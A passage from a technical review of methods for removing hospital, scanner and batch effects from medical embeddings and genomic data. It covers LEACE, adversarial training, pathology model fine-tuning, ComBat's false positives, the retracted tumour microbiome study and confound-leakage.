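LEACE doesn't train a site classifier, so it avoids this fault. But when hospital and disease are correlated, the hospitals' average embeddings differ partly because of the disease, and LEACE removes that difference too. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, in that case, any correction that equalises the averages either deletes the linear signal of disease or leaves the hospital linearly readable among patients with the same diagnosis.

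The two-hospital example (V = 0.6) shows why. After centring, diseased patients averaged 0.2 at A and 0.8 at B, so the feature still distinguished the hospitals among these patients. LEACE gives the same values if another number in the embedding identifies the hospital. The table uses He and colleagues' formula to show how much this harms a disease model, assuming diseased and healthy patients originally differ by two standard deviations.

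| Pair of patients to rank | Share of pairs | Difference after erasure (standard deviations) | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased from A, healthy from B | 64% | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Both from the same hospital | 32% | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| Diseased from B, healthy from A | 4% | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| All pairs | 100% | | 0.79 |

Without erasure, the disease signal alone would give an AUROC of 0.92 for every kind of pair. Erasure weakens the signal for the most common pairs and strengthens it for the rarest. He and colleagues compared such predictions with measured losses for 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and the two agreed fairly closely.

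They also studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest drain, the shortcut mentioned earlier. Of the 1,423 X-rays with a drain, 1,253 also showed pneumothorax, which gives a V of 0.54. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the drain among patients with the same diagnosis, even though overall they did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. A site classifier should therefore be run within each label after erasure as well as before.

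*LEACE* reports a similar effect in an experiment that erased gender from embeddings of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession, the typical gap between the shares of men and women classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings. The gap can persist because men and women can have the same average embedding overall and still differ within a profession.

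TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, removes the differences between groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. This is like protecting the label in ComBat, but the fitted formula is the same for everyone, so it can be applied to a new patient without knowing their diagnosis or hospital. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear models had lost with LEACE, while the drain remained about as detectable within each diagnosis as after LEACE. The developer still needs enough patients in every combination of site and label to fit the formula. He and colleagues required at least 50 per combination, and hospital A has only 20 healthy patients.

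### Training against a site classifier

Adversarial training tries to keep the site out of a model's internal features while the model learns. An encoder turns each scan into features, and a disease classifier predicts the diagnosis from them. A site classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the hospital from the same features. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the site classifier so that it identifies the hospital better.
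2. Update the encoder and the disease classifier to reduce: disease error − λ × site classifier's error.

The second step trains the encoder to produce features that make the disease classifier more accurate and the site classifier less accurate. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the second goal relative to the first.

Adversarial training automates the practice, criticised earlier, of correcting until a site classifier fails. When hospital and disease are correlated, the encoder must discard information about the disease to reduce the adversary's site predictions to chance accuracy.

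An adversary's failure to predict the site also does not prove that the site information is gone, because another classifier might succeed. A linear adversary, for example, would miss the nonlinear patterns that ComBat leaves behind.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an encoder that still uses the unwanted attribute can leave the adversary exactly as inaccurate as an encoder that doesn't use it. The encoder that uses the attribute can also give the main classifier a wider margin, so training will select it.

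They measured the remaining dependence with a spuriousness score, calculated on the uncommon combinations of attribute and label:

score = |1 − accuracy of the model / accuracy of a model that does not use the attribute|

For the two hospitals, those combinations are A's healthy patients and B's diseased ones. If a model classifies 60% of them correctly and a model that ignores the hospital classifies 80% correctly, the score is 0.25.

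On the contradiction task, adversarial training lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. The adversary's accuracy had fallen to roughly the level the label alone would allow, so by that measure the removal looked complete. On two sets of tweets, where the attributes were the author's gender or race, the score barely improved. On the artificial task, the score was zero after ordinary training but not after adversarial training. Classifiers that initially depended little on the attribute also came to depend on it more during adversarial training.

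These were text classifiers, and the proof assumes a simpler network than most medical models use. The score is still a better test of an adversarially trained disease model than the adversary's accuracy is, provided the test set contains enough of the uncommon combinations.

### PathoROB and combined corrections

Kömen and colleagues, whose site classifiers had found hospital traces in nine pathology models, later built a benchmark called PathoROB. It uses patches of lymph node tissue from Camelyon, oesophageal tissue from the Tolkach-ESCA collection, and several cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that it covers 28 types of tissue or cancer from 34 medical centres. Its main score is the later version of the robustness index, whose balance point is 0.5.

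Ebbert and Della Corte report that none of the 20 models was fully robust, with the scores mentioned earlier ranging from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692), though larger training sets may also come from more hospitals or be used with better training methods.

A model's average can hide large differences between collections. For Phikon-v2, Filiot and colleagues reported index values of 0.768 on the oesophageal patches, 0.619 on TCGA and 0.019 on Camelyon. On Camelyon, almost all the neighbours that the index counts came from the same centre as the patch but showed the other type of tissue. An auditor should therefore look at the result for the collection closest to the intended use.

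Kömen and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of the centre by combining stain normalisation of the images with batch correction of the embeddings. Ebbert and Della Corte report that even this combination could not eliminate the drops in performance between medical centres. Earlier experiments showed that each method alone leaves some traces of the centre, and some of these may remain when both are used.

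### Fine-tuning pathology models for robustness

Developers can also fine-tune the foundation model itself, often with contrastive training, which trains it to give similar embeddings to matched images and different embeddings to unmatched ones. If the matched images show the same tissue with different stains or scanners, the model learns to ignore those differences. In genomics, RUV with replicates also relies on matched samples, but it subtracts a linear pattern, whereas fine-tuning can change every layer of a network.

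Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten pathology models in July 2026. They say their method needs no labels, but their main text does not explain how it works. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved. The table shows scores for six of the ten models before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Robustness index | Index on Camelyon | Whole-slide tasks (average, %) | Linear classifiers on patches (score) |
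|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.544 → 0.901 | 55.6 → 57.3 | 86.3 → 85.5 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.799 → 0.935 | 55.4 → 56.8 | 84.8 → 85.1 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.478 → 0.907 | 54.6 → 58.0 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 0.717 → 0.842 | 56.7 → 56.9 | 83.5 → 82.4 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.019 → 0.702 | 54.1 → 55.8 | 79.3 → 80.7 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 0.011 → 0.244 | 53.3 → 55.0 | 80.2 → 79.8 |

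The change in Phikon-v2 was particularly clear on Camelyon. Before fine-tuning, clusters of similar patches partly matched the medical centres and did not separate tumour from normal tissue at all. Afterwards, the clusters largely separated tumour from normal tissue and were almost unrelated to the centre. None of Camelyon's five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the model had not memorised how to correct for them. However, Phikon's index there stayed far below 0.5, so fine-tuning is not enough for every model.

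Filiot and colleagues report a 43% improvement in performance across three sets of tasks, with no trade-off. That figure measures how far the models moved up a ranking of ten original and ten fine-tuned models. The scores themselves changed little. The average on 63 whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9% to 56.6%, and all ten models gained. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, with nine models gaining.

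For linear classifiers on patches, the average score hardly changed. Six models gained and four lost, by up to 1.1 points. Losses on individual tasks could be larger. For example, UNI2-h's AUROC for predicting HER2 status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 66.6% to 63.8%. With so many tasks, some of these changes will be noise, but a hospital that needs a model for one task should test the fine-tuned model on that task before switching to it.

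A second study, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), found a similar pattern. The index rose by 0.048 to 0.366 for every model and tended towards about 0.9. On TCGA, however, every model's nearest neighbours for a patch matched its cancer type slightly less often after fine-tuning. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead used strongly altered images to train a small add-on to a model. Models with the add-on showed fewer signs of information specific to one data set.

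Filiot and colleagues also examined where in a network the improvement arises. In the final embeddings of the model H-Optimus-0, changing the scanner seemed mainly to shift all the patches in one direction, which a linear correction could reverse. They then used features from each layer to search for the same piece of tissue among images from other scanners. The fine-tuned model reached a given level of success about eight layers earlier than the original, and its final score was higher, at 0.99 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

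They conclude that correcting only the final embeddings can reduce the scanner's effect but not remove it entirely. The layer-by-layer results support this only indirectly, because they do not show how well ComBat or LEACE would have worked on the same images. As Filiot and colleagues acknowledge, the robustness index is only a proxy, and a disease model built on embeddings with a high index could still fail at a new hospital.

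### Correcting, rebalancing or retraining

For a single disease model, rebalancing the training data is usually the best first step, as long as every site has enough cases of each label. The site trace remains, but it no longer helps predict the label, as in the earlier patch experiment by Kömen and colleagues. However, each new label needs its own balanced data set. Adding varied data can also help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found foundation models particularly robust when their training slides included a small number with varied stains.

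Correcting the embeddings makes more sense when discarding cases would leave too few, or when a hospital receives embeddings from a model it cannot change. The correction takes very little computation. LEACE is suitable when site and label are nearly independent, and TC-LEACE when they are moderately correlated and every combination of site and label has enough patients. Correction also helps search and clustering, as Fan and colleagues' results show, because both use the distances between embeddings directly and have no training step that could learn to ignore the site.

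Retraining the foundation model takes the most computing power and requires access to its weights, but every later task can benefit. A hospital can often get the same benefit by choosing a different model. Virchow2 had a higher robustness index before fine-tuning (0.858) than Phikon-v2 had afterwards (0.806). Newer models may do better, and *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its own three models are the most robust of those it compared.

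Fine-tuning on matched images can also help when V is 1, where rebalancing is impossible and erasing site information would also erase the disease signal. The matched images show what a scanner or stain does to the same tissue, much as a reference sample does in a laboratory. They do not show how hospitals differ in selecting patients or preparing tissue before staining, so a model could still use those differences as a shortcut.

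## Corrections that create false signals

A correction can also add a pattern that was never in the data. Genomics has several published cases, including a cancer study that *Nature* retracted in 2024. These errors are easy to miss because the results seem to improve, with more genes differing between the groups or a classifier becoming more accurate.

### Protecting the label, then ignoring the batches

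The earlier example of a correction that protects the label had no noise, so the regression estimated the scanner effect exactly. With real scans the estimate will be slightly off, and the correction will shift every scan from hospital A by the error. If the scanner adds 2 and the regression estimates 2.3, all of A's scans end up 0.3 too low. A has 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones, so the error lowers the diseased average by 0.24 and the healthy average by 0.06, which changes the gap between them by 0.18.

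Errors in the other direction are just as likely, so the estimated effect of the disease is right on average. But Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that comparing the groups in the corrected data with a standard test that leaves out the hospitals overstates the certainty of the result. The test treats the corrected readings as independent, even though all the readings in a batch share the same error.

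The size of the overstatement follows from a short calculation. If two groups contain n₁ and n₂ scans, the variance of the difference between their averages is σ² / ν, where σ² is the noise variance of one scan and

ν = n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

The regression estimates the effect of the disease by comparing patients within each hospital. Each hospital has 80 patients with one label and 20 with the other, so ν = 80 × 20 / 100 = 16 per hospital, or 32 in total. The later test compares 100 diseased patients with 100 healthy ones and so assumes ν = 100 × 100 / 200 = 50. Its test statistic is too large by a factor of √(50 / 32) = 1.25.

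For n scans divided equally between two labels and two hospitals, each hospital has n(1 + V)/4 scans with its more common label and n(1 − V)/4 with the other. Therefore

actual ν = 2 × [n(1 + V)/4 × n(1 − V)/4] / (n/2) = n(1 − V²)/4

assumed ν = n/4

inflation of the test statistic = √(assumed ν / actual ν) = 1 / √(1 − V²)

As before, the data are worth only n(1 − V²) balanced scans, but the test counts all n. The table shows the effect on features that do not differ between the labels at all:

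| V | Inflation | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives per 10,000 tests at p < 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 6% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 12% | 19 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 39% | 900 |

The last column matters most in genomics, because a study that tests thousands of genes must use very strict thresholds. Collecting more data does not help, since n cancels out of the formula. Nygaard and colleagues saw this with random numbers in place of gene readings. They split two groups 1:5 and 5:1 between two batches (V = 0.67), added batch effects to a tenth of the genes and applied ComBat with the label protected. The p-values were too small with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

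Nygaard and colleagues had come across the problem in their own work. At the time, ComBat's developers recommended protecting the label, and 466 articles had cited the method. Nygaard and colleagues looked at some of these articles, and none of those they checked discussed the risk. The developers have since changed the documentation.

### A drug and its generic version

Nygaard and colleagues illustrated the problem with a published comparison of the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone and a generic version. Researchers had treated cells with one of the two drugs and measured gene expression on 17 chips, each holding six samples. There were 34 samples for Copaxone and 11 for the generic, and several chips had samples for only one drug. When Nygaard and colleagues applied ComBat with the treatment protected and then ran a standard test, they found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs.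 They found only 11 such genes when they left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the test.

The original researchers replied in *Letter to the Editor response* (Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind, 2016). They accepted that correction can exaggerate significance, but attributed the low count of 11 to Nygaard and colleagues averaging the two readings of each sample, which came from two strips of the chip. Towfic and colleagues kept the readings separate, modelled the correlation between them and included the chip in the test. They then found 1,474 differences, and two other models gave 1,749 and 1,968.

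The reply shows that the count depends heavily on how an analyst treats repeated readings, but not that the larger counts are right. Two readings of one sample give little more information about differences between samples than their average does, so the jump from 11 to 1,474 may mean that the model gave the second reading too much weight as independent evidence. Nygaard and colleagues had themselves warned that the strips strongly influence the result with or without a batch correction.

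Their second example, from the original ComBat article, had a much milder imbalance, with 18 treated samples and 12 controls in three batches. ComBat followed by a standard test gave 1,003 significant readings, while including the batch in the test instead gave 377. V is only 0.23 here, so the formula predicts an inflation of about 3%, which seems too little to explain the gap. ComBat also rescales each batch's spread and shares information across genes, and either could change the count. A long gene list after ComBat is therefore not always caused by confounding, and calculating V helps show whether confounding could explain it.

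Including the batch in the final test avoids the inflation. If that is impossible, Nygaard and colleagues suggest a rough check, which is to repeat the test on a random share of the samples equal to 1 − V² and see whether the findings hold. When V = 0.6, that share is 128 of the 200 scans. The order of the genes is more reliable than their p-values, so a laboratory can still use the top of the list to decide what to measure again.

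### ComBat on random numbers

With real data, nobody knows how many of the 2,011 genes truly differ. In *Simulating ComBat*, Zindler, Frieling and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by generating data with no disease effect and no batch effect. They worked with DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA that laboratories measure at hundreds of thousands of sites. They calculated the average and spread of methylation at each of 758,289 sites in 69 patients, then drew random numbers with the same averages and spreads.

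They assigned the simulated samples to cases and controls and passed them through ChAMP, a standard analysis package that runs ComBat and automatically protects the label. ComBat corrected for the chip and for the sample's row on it. The table shows how many sites then differed significantly between cases and controls after the usual adjustment for multiple testing; the correct number is zero.

| Arrangement of cases and controls | 48 samples on 6 chips | 768 samples on 96 chips |
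|---|---|---|
| Balanced across chips | 3,160 | 0 |
| Random | 5,597 | 118 |
| Unbalanced | 109,097 | about 518,000 |

In the unbalanced arrangement, the larger study produced false differences at more than two thirds of all sites. The balanced arrangement also failed in the small study. Zindler and colleagues present this as contrary to earlier reports, but Nygaard and colleagues had allowed for it. Correcting for eight rows and six chips means estimating 12 offsets from 48 samples. Each estimate absorbs some of the noise, so the corrected data look less noisy than they are, even when V is 0. This part of the problem does shrink as samples are added.

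Running ComBat without the label produced almost no false sites, but in the unbalanced arrangement it made the p-values too large, so it would have hidden real differences. When Zindler and colleagues instead added simulated batch effects to the unbalanced data and did not correct them, they got about 42,000 false sites on average, and the number varied hugely from run to run.

They also simulated the layouts of two real studies whose researchers had become suspicious of their own results after using ComBat. For each layout they fed in nothing but noise:

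| Study | Significant sites in the real data | Significant sites in pure noise with the same layout |
|---|---|---|
| Price and Robinson, first comparison | 9,612 | 11,271 |
| Price and Robinson, second comparison | 19,214 | 23,477 |
| Buhule and colleagues | 94,191 | 103,189 |

Noise alone was enough to produce all of these counts. Zindler and colleagues then looked for other affected studies and found 54 papers published since 2018 that used ComBat on the same types of array. None included enough detail to repeat the check, and nearly three quarters reported only that ComBat was used.

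### Modelling the correlation

Subtracting a batch's average from its samples makes the corrected readings correlated. If a batch contains two scans with readings a and b, the corrected readings are (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, so either one determines the other. The correlation is weaker in larger batches, and in unbalanced designs it also extends to samples in other batches.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping ComBat and accounting for this correlation afterwards, in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*. When a correction changes only the averages, the correlation between any two samples depends on the layout of labels and batches, so an analyst can calculate it without the readings. The final test uses generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows for correlated samples. The calculated correlation matrix cannot be inverted, as the example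 with two scans suggests, so the method adds a small amount of artificial noise. The analyst has to choose that amount, and a poor choice reduces statistical power.

They tested the method on simulated data with the layout of the bladder cancer samples. Of 20,000 genes, 2,000 really differed between cancers and controls. The table compares two versions of the simulation, one where the batches had similar spreads and one where their spreads were very different. An accurate test would have 5% false positives.

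| Analysis | False positives, similar spreads | Real differences found | False positives, different spreads | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% | 97.3% | 22.6% | 93.1% |
| Batch included in the test | 5.1% | 98.5% | 8.1% | 90.0% |
| ComBat, then a standard test | 18.3% | 99.6% | 3.4% | 98.2% |
| ComBat, then a test that models the correlation | 4.8% | 98.6% | 0.6% | 94.0% |

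In this layout, V between cancer and batch is 0.69. The formula therefore predicts about 16% false positives for ComBat followed by a standard test, close to the 18.3% that Li and colleagues observed. After adjustment for multiple testing, 39% of the genes that were significant in this analysis were false positives. Modelling the correlation reduced that share to under 4%.

When the batches had similar spreads, including the batch in the test worked just as well. No method was best by every measure when the spreads were very different. ComBat with a standard test no longer produced too many false positives, and modelling the correlation made the test so strict that it missed more real differences. Li and colleagues advise against using their own method in that situation.

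On the Copaxone data, using ComBat alone gave 1,928 significant genes, and modelling the correlation reduced that to none. Analyses of this same experiment have now found anywhere from 0 to about 2,000 differences. Too few chips carried both drugs to determine how many genes actually differ.

### The cancer microbiome

Besides exaggerating p-values, a correction can create a false signal that a predictive model learns to use. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that tumours contain microbes characteristic of the type of cancer. They searched 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas for sequences from bacteria and viruses. They then trained models to tell each cancer from all the others, and most of the models were 95 to 100% accurate. For 20 cancers, the models worked on microbial DNA in patients' blood, which suggested a new kind of diagnostic test. According to Retraction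 Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, the study was key to the founding of the company Micronoma and was cited 610 times.

Several sequencing centres had processed the samples, so Poore and colleagues corrected for the centre and other technical factors. They first used Voom, which was designed for gene expression, to convert sequence counts to a logarithmic scale. They then used SNM, a supervised normalisation, to remove the estimated technical effects.

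*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and found two errors. One occurred before the correction. Many of the supposedly bacterial sequences were human, because the reference database lacked the human genome and contained unfinished bacterial genomes with stretches of human DNA. In the bladder cancer samples, the original study counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* sequences per sample, and the reanalysis counted 36.

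The other error arose in the correction. The most important feature for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp and other crustaceans. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any sequences from it, and that sample contained two. After normalisation, though, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the same value, 3.078874655. A rule that selected every sample with a value no higher than this would find those 71 and wrongly include only 77 of all the other samples, even though none of the adrenocortical patients had the virus.

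The same thing happened within single cancers. All 906 head and neck samples had zero sequences from another virus, *Mulikevirus*. After normalisation, the healthy tissue had lower values than the tumours, and the model gave this virus more weight than any other feature.

To measure how much of the accuracy could come from such values, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing for a model to learn. They replaced each zero with its normalised value, which gave a table of 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes, and ran the original study's code on it. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 types, the models matched or beat the published ones.

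### How empty features became informative

An earlier letter, *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023), explains part of the mechanism. Voom turned zeros into other numbers, and the adjustment for technical factors then shifted those numbers by different amounts for different centres. Because centre and cancer type were closely linked, the shift also indicated the cancer type. Poore and colleagues had replied that the normalised values for *Hepandensovirus* differed by only 0.006, which they considered insignificant.

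They would have been right about an ordinary measurement, where noise would hide a difference of 0.006. But a feature that is zero in every sample has no noise. If a correction moves all of one group's values to 3.079 and all of another's to 3.085, a decision tree can separate the groups perfectly with one threshold. The problem was worse for rare cancers, because the training procedure repeated their samples up to 230 times to balance the groups.

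*Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the data on ten cancer types came only from the University of North Carolina. This can't fully explain the result, because adrenocortical carcinoma was one of those ten, and its *Hepandensovirus* values also differed from those of nearly all the other samples from the same centre. Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where the normalisation went wrong. In a comment below Retraction Watch's report, Aaron Thomason proposed another cause and posted code to support it. According to Thomason, the study's own filter had marked 58 uninformative microbes for removal, including *Hepandensovirus*, but they stayed in the data and may have distorted Voom's estimates.

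### The defence and the retractions

Poore and most of the original team defended the findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the normalisation had not used the cancer types. To test whether it had still created the signal, they trained separate models on data from each of seven sequencing centres, once with raw counts and once with normalised counts. The raw and normalised models were about equally accurate and relied on similar microbes. ConQuR, a newer correction designed for microbes, gave similar results. When they shuffled the counts or the cancer labels, accuracy dropped, as it should. They also repeated the analysis with stricter removal of human sequences and still found differences between cancers.

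The comparison within centres is a sensible test and provides evidence that the raw counts differ between cancers. But those counts included the misidentified human sequences, which could themselves vary with the type of tumour. Testing one centre at a time also cannot detect a false signal from differences between centres, and the published models had learned from all the centres together. The shuffling appears to have happened after normalisation. If so, it would have destroyed an artificial signal as thoroughly as a real one. None of these tests explains how models could recognise cancers from microbes with no sequences at all.

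*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, four months after the defence appeared. The notice, as Retraction Watch reproduces it, states that expert reviewers had considered both sides and that some of the conclusions were "no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction.

By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the same data. One was a model of breast cancer survival whose features included *Methanothermus*, a microbe from hot deep-sea vents. Another had used the normalised values to predict patients' prognosis and response to drugs. *Retraction Note* (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025) explains that the team repeated this work with an updated method, could not reproduce the results and withdrew the paper. Researchers who never ran the correction themselves had picked up its error by reusing the corrected data.

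Researchers still dispute whether most tumours have characteristic microbes. Some links are solid, such as the one between human papillomavirus and cervical cancer, which Zhu and colleagues note has survived the stricter methods. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* compared the microbes that the two camps now report for the same samples. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancers, depending on the direction of the comparison, one camp's profile of a cancer resembled the other camp's profile of the same cancer more than it resembled profiles of other cancers. The study concludes that the signatures are biological. But both camps started from the same sequencing data, so traces of the centre or the laboratory's reagents could produce the same agreement. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a recent review, considers the matter unresolved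 for tissues with very few microbes.

### Confound-leakage

The zeros were an extreme case, but the same problem can occur with ordinary data and a much simpler correction. Many researchers remove a confounder by regressing it out, which means predicting each feature from the confounder and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted values. When the confounder is the hospital, this is the same as centring. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found that this procedure can add information about the confounder to the features it is meant to clean.

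Take a feature that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a scan used contrast dye, with 100 scans from each hospital:

| Hospital | Original value | Scans | Value after subtracting the hospital's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 51 | 0.49 |
| A | 0 | 49 | −0.51 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 50 | −0.50 |

After the correction, the feature's four possible values identify the hospital every time, although the feature carried almost no information about the hospital before. A linear model cannot use this information, but a decision tree can with only three thresholds. If the disease is more common at one hospital, the tree can again use the hospital to predict the disease.

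Hamdan and colleagues showed this with simulated features of this kind. When a 0-or-1 feature was perfectly balanced between the groups, a tree trained after the correction scored an AUROC of 0.50. After they swapped two values, which slightly unbalanced the feature, the AUROC rose to 1.00.

Continuous features can also reveal the hospital if their distributions have different shapes. Suppose half of A's scans have the value 0 and half have 10, while all of B's have 10. The best guess of the hospital from the raw value is right 75% of the time. Subtracting each hospital's average moves A's scans to −5 and 5 and B's to 0, which raises the accuracy to 100%.

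Hamdan and colleagues tested the upper limit of this effect by using the most extreme confounder possible, the label itself, although no developer would do this. In one example, a small decision tree predicted which customers of a bank would open a deposit account. Its AUROC rose from 0.75 on the original features to 0.98 after regressing out the label, even though the corrected features were almost identical to the originals (a median correlation of 0.99). They then shuffled every feature among the customers, which destroyed any real relationship with the label. On the shuffled data, the AUROC was 0.48 without the correction, about what guessing would give, and 0.99 with it.

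Across ten public data sets, regressing out the label improved the predictions of decision trees in eight and of random forests and neural networks in seven. Linear models got worse, as they should when a correction removes information about the label. With artificial confounders whose correlation with the label ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, random forests still showed signs of leakage in five of the ten data sets. A real confounder can leak only the information it contains, but for the two hospitals that would be enough for a model to reach an AUROC of 0.80 without using any sign of disease.

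Their clinical example used speech recordings from 126 people, about half of them with ADHD. A random forest identified ADHD from 6,016 features of the recordings with an AUROC of 0.71. Many people with ADHD are also depressed, so a developer might want to make sure the model does not simply detect depression. Regressing out a depression score raised the AUROC to 0.91. The corrected model still scored 0.84 on shuffled features, so most of its apparent accuracy came from the depression score that the correction was supposed to remove. A clinic using this model could diagnose ADHD in people who were only depressed. Estimating the correction from healthy people alone, a common precaution, did not prevent the leak.

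A better score after correction is therefore a warning sign, though it can be legitimate. Removing a scanner effect can uncover a real sign of disease, which may be why centring improved predictions for the placentas described earlier. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that models predicted scores on a cognitive test slightly better after the researchers removed the effects of age, sex and education. The researchers suspected leakage, because those three variables were strongly related to the scores and should have helped the uncorrected model.

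The risk grows with the number of features, and embeddings have hundreds. It is greatest for features with few distinct values, such as counts, ages in whole years or numbers that are often exactly zero. ComBat also shifts each site's values, so it could cause the same problem. That might explain why a nonlinear classifier identified the site better from some BrainLM embeddings after ComBat than before. But the differences were small, and nobody has tested this explanation.

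### Running the whole pipeline on data with no signal

Running the whole analysis, from normalisation to the final test score, on data that cannot contain the answer would have exposed both the shrimp virus and the depression score. The auditor keeps the real list of patients with their sites and labels, replaces the measurements, and repeats the analysis with the same settings. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the pipeline.

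The check has to scramble the measurements before the correction. Permutation tests often shuffle the labels instead, which also breaks the link between site and label. In the two-hospital example, V would fall from 0.6 to about 0.06 on average, and the check would miss the inflation of 1.25 that remains in the real analysis. In the microbiome study, shuffled cancer types would no longer have matched the centres, so the models would have failed and the pipeline would have looked sound. Shuffling after the correction also fails, because it scrambles whatever the correction added.

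The replacement data should share any properties of the real data that might lead the correction to create false signals. Zindler and colleagues showed that random numbers with realistic averages and spreads are enough to reveal exaggerated p-values. Such numbers would not reveal leakage through features with only a few distinct values, because random decimals hardly ever repeat. Shuffling each real feature among the patients preserves its repeated values and skew. For sparse data, where many features are nearly empty, it is worth adding some features that are zero for everyone, although some programs discard these or stop with an error.

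Even a test with shuffled features can miss a leak. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the leak depended on the feature having a different distribution in each group, and ordinary shuffling erased that difference. The leak reappeared when they shuffled the feature only among samples with the same confounder value. Data shuffled this way still contain the batch effect, so a model can score above chance without any correction, and the auditor has to compare the scores with and without it. In the simulation, the correction raised the share of variation that the model explained from 29% to 42%, although the feature was related to the outcome only through the confounder.

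One run can mislead, particularly with few patients, so the auditor should repeat the check many times and look at the range of scores. For a model, the AUROC should centre on 0.5, unless the pipeline also gives the model the site as an input. In that case the two-hospital data would yield an AUROC of 0.80 from noise, so the auditor should compare the scores with 0.80 instead. For a list of features, about 5% should have p-values below 0.05, and almost none should remain significant after adjustment for multiple testing.

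The check takes computing time but little expertise, and users can run it without understanding the software. Zindler and colleagues, who are clinicians, point out that ChAMP alone depends on 233 other packages, far more than any user could inspect for errors.

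## Corrections that erase real signals or use the test labels

When site and label are linked, a correction that does not protect the label removes part of the real signal. In the two-hospital example, centring shrank the disease effect from 1 to 0.64. Protecting the label can require knowing the diagnosis of every test patient. *Impact of leakage on data harmonization in machine learning pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each choice.

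### Predicting age from four collections of brain scans

Nieto and colleagues took scans of 118 healthy people from each of four single-site collections, choosing the people so that the collections' age ranges did not overlap: 19 to 26, 27 to 40, 41 to 60 and 61 to 79. They then used a regression model to predict age from grey matter volume at 3,747 points in the brain.

Without correction, the age predictions were wrong by 6.2 years on average. After ComBat without age as a protected covariate, the error rose to 15.9 years because the model predicted roughly the whole group's average age for everyone. About 94% of the variation in age was between the collections, and ComBat had removed it along with the scanner differences. Protecting age reduced the error to 4.3 years, but only by using the true ages of the people in the test set.

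They repeated the experiment with three collections that each covered ages 19 to 77 evenly. Every version then had an error between 6.0 and 6.3 years, including ComBat without age.

Three other tasks followed the same pattern. The models predicted sex from brain scans, dementia or mild cognitive impairment from the thickness of 74 brain structures, and death in hospital from the blood tests of patients with sepsis. For each task, Nieto and colleagues built one data set where site and label were strongly linked and one where they were independent. The "site alone" column shows how well a predictor that uses only the site would do, given the make-up of each data set. The last column shows the results of their own method, explained below.

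| Task | Site and label | Site alone | No correction | ComBat without label | ComBat with test labels | Every label tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (error in years) | linked | 3.5 | 6.2 | 15.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Age (error in years) | independent | 15 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Sex (AUROC) | linked | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sex (AUROC) | independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
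| Dementia or impairment (AUROC) | linked | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Dementia or impairment (AUROC) | independent | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis (AUROC) | linked | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
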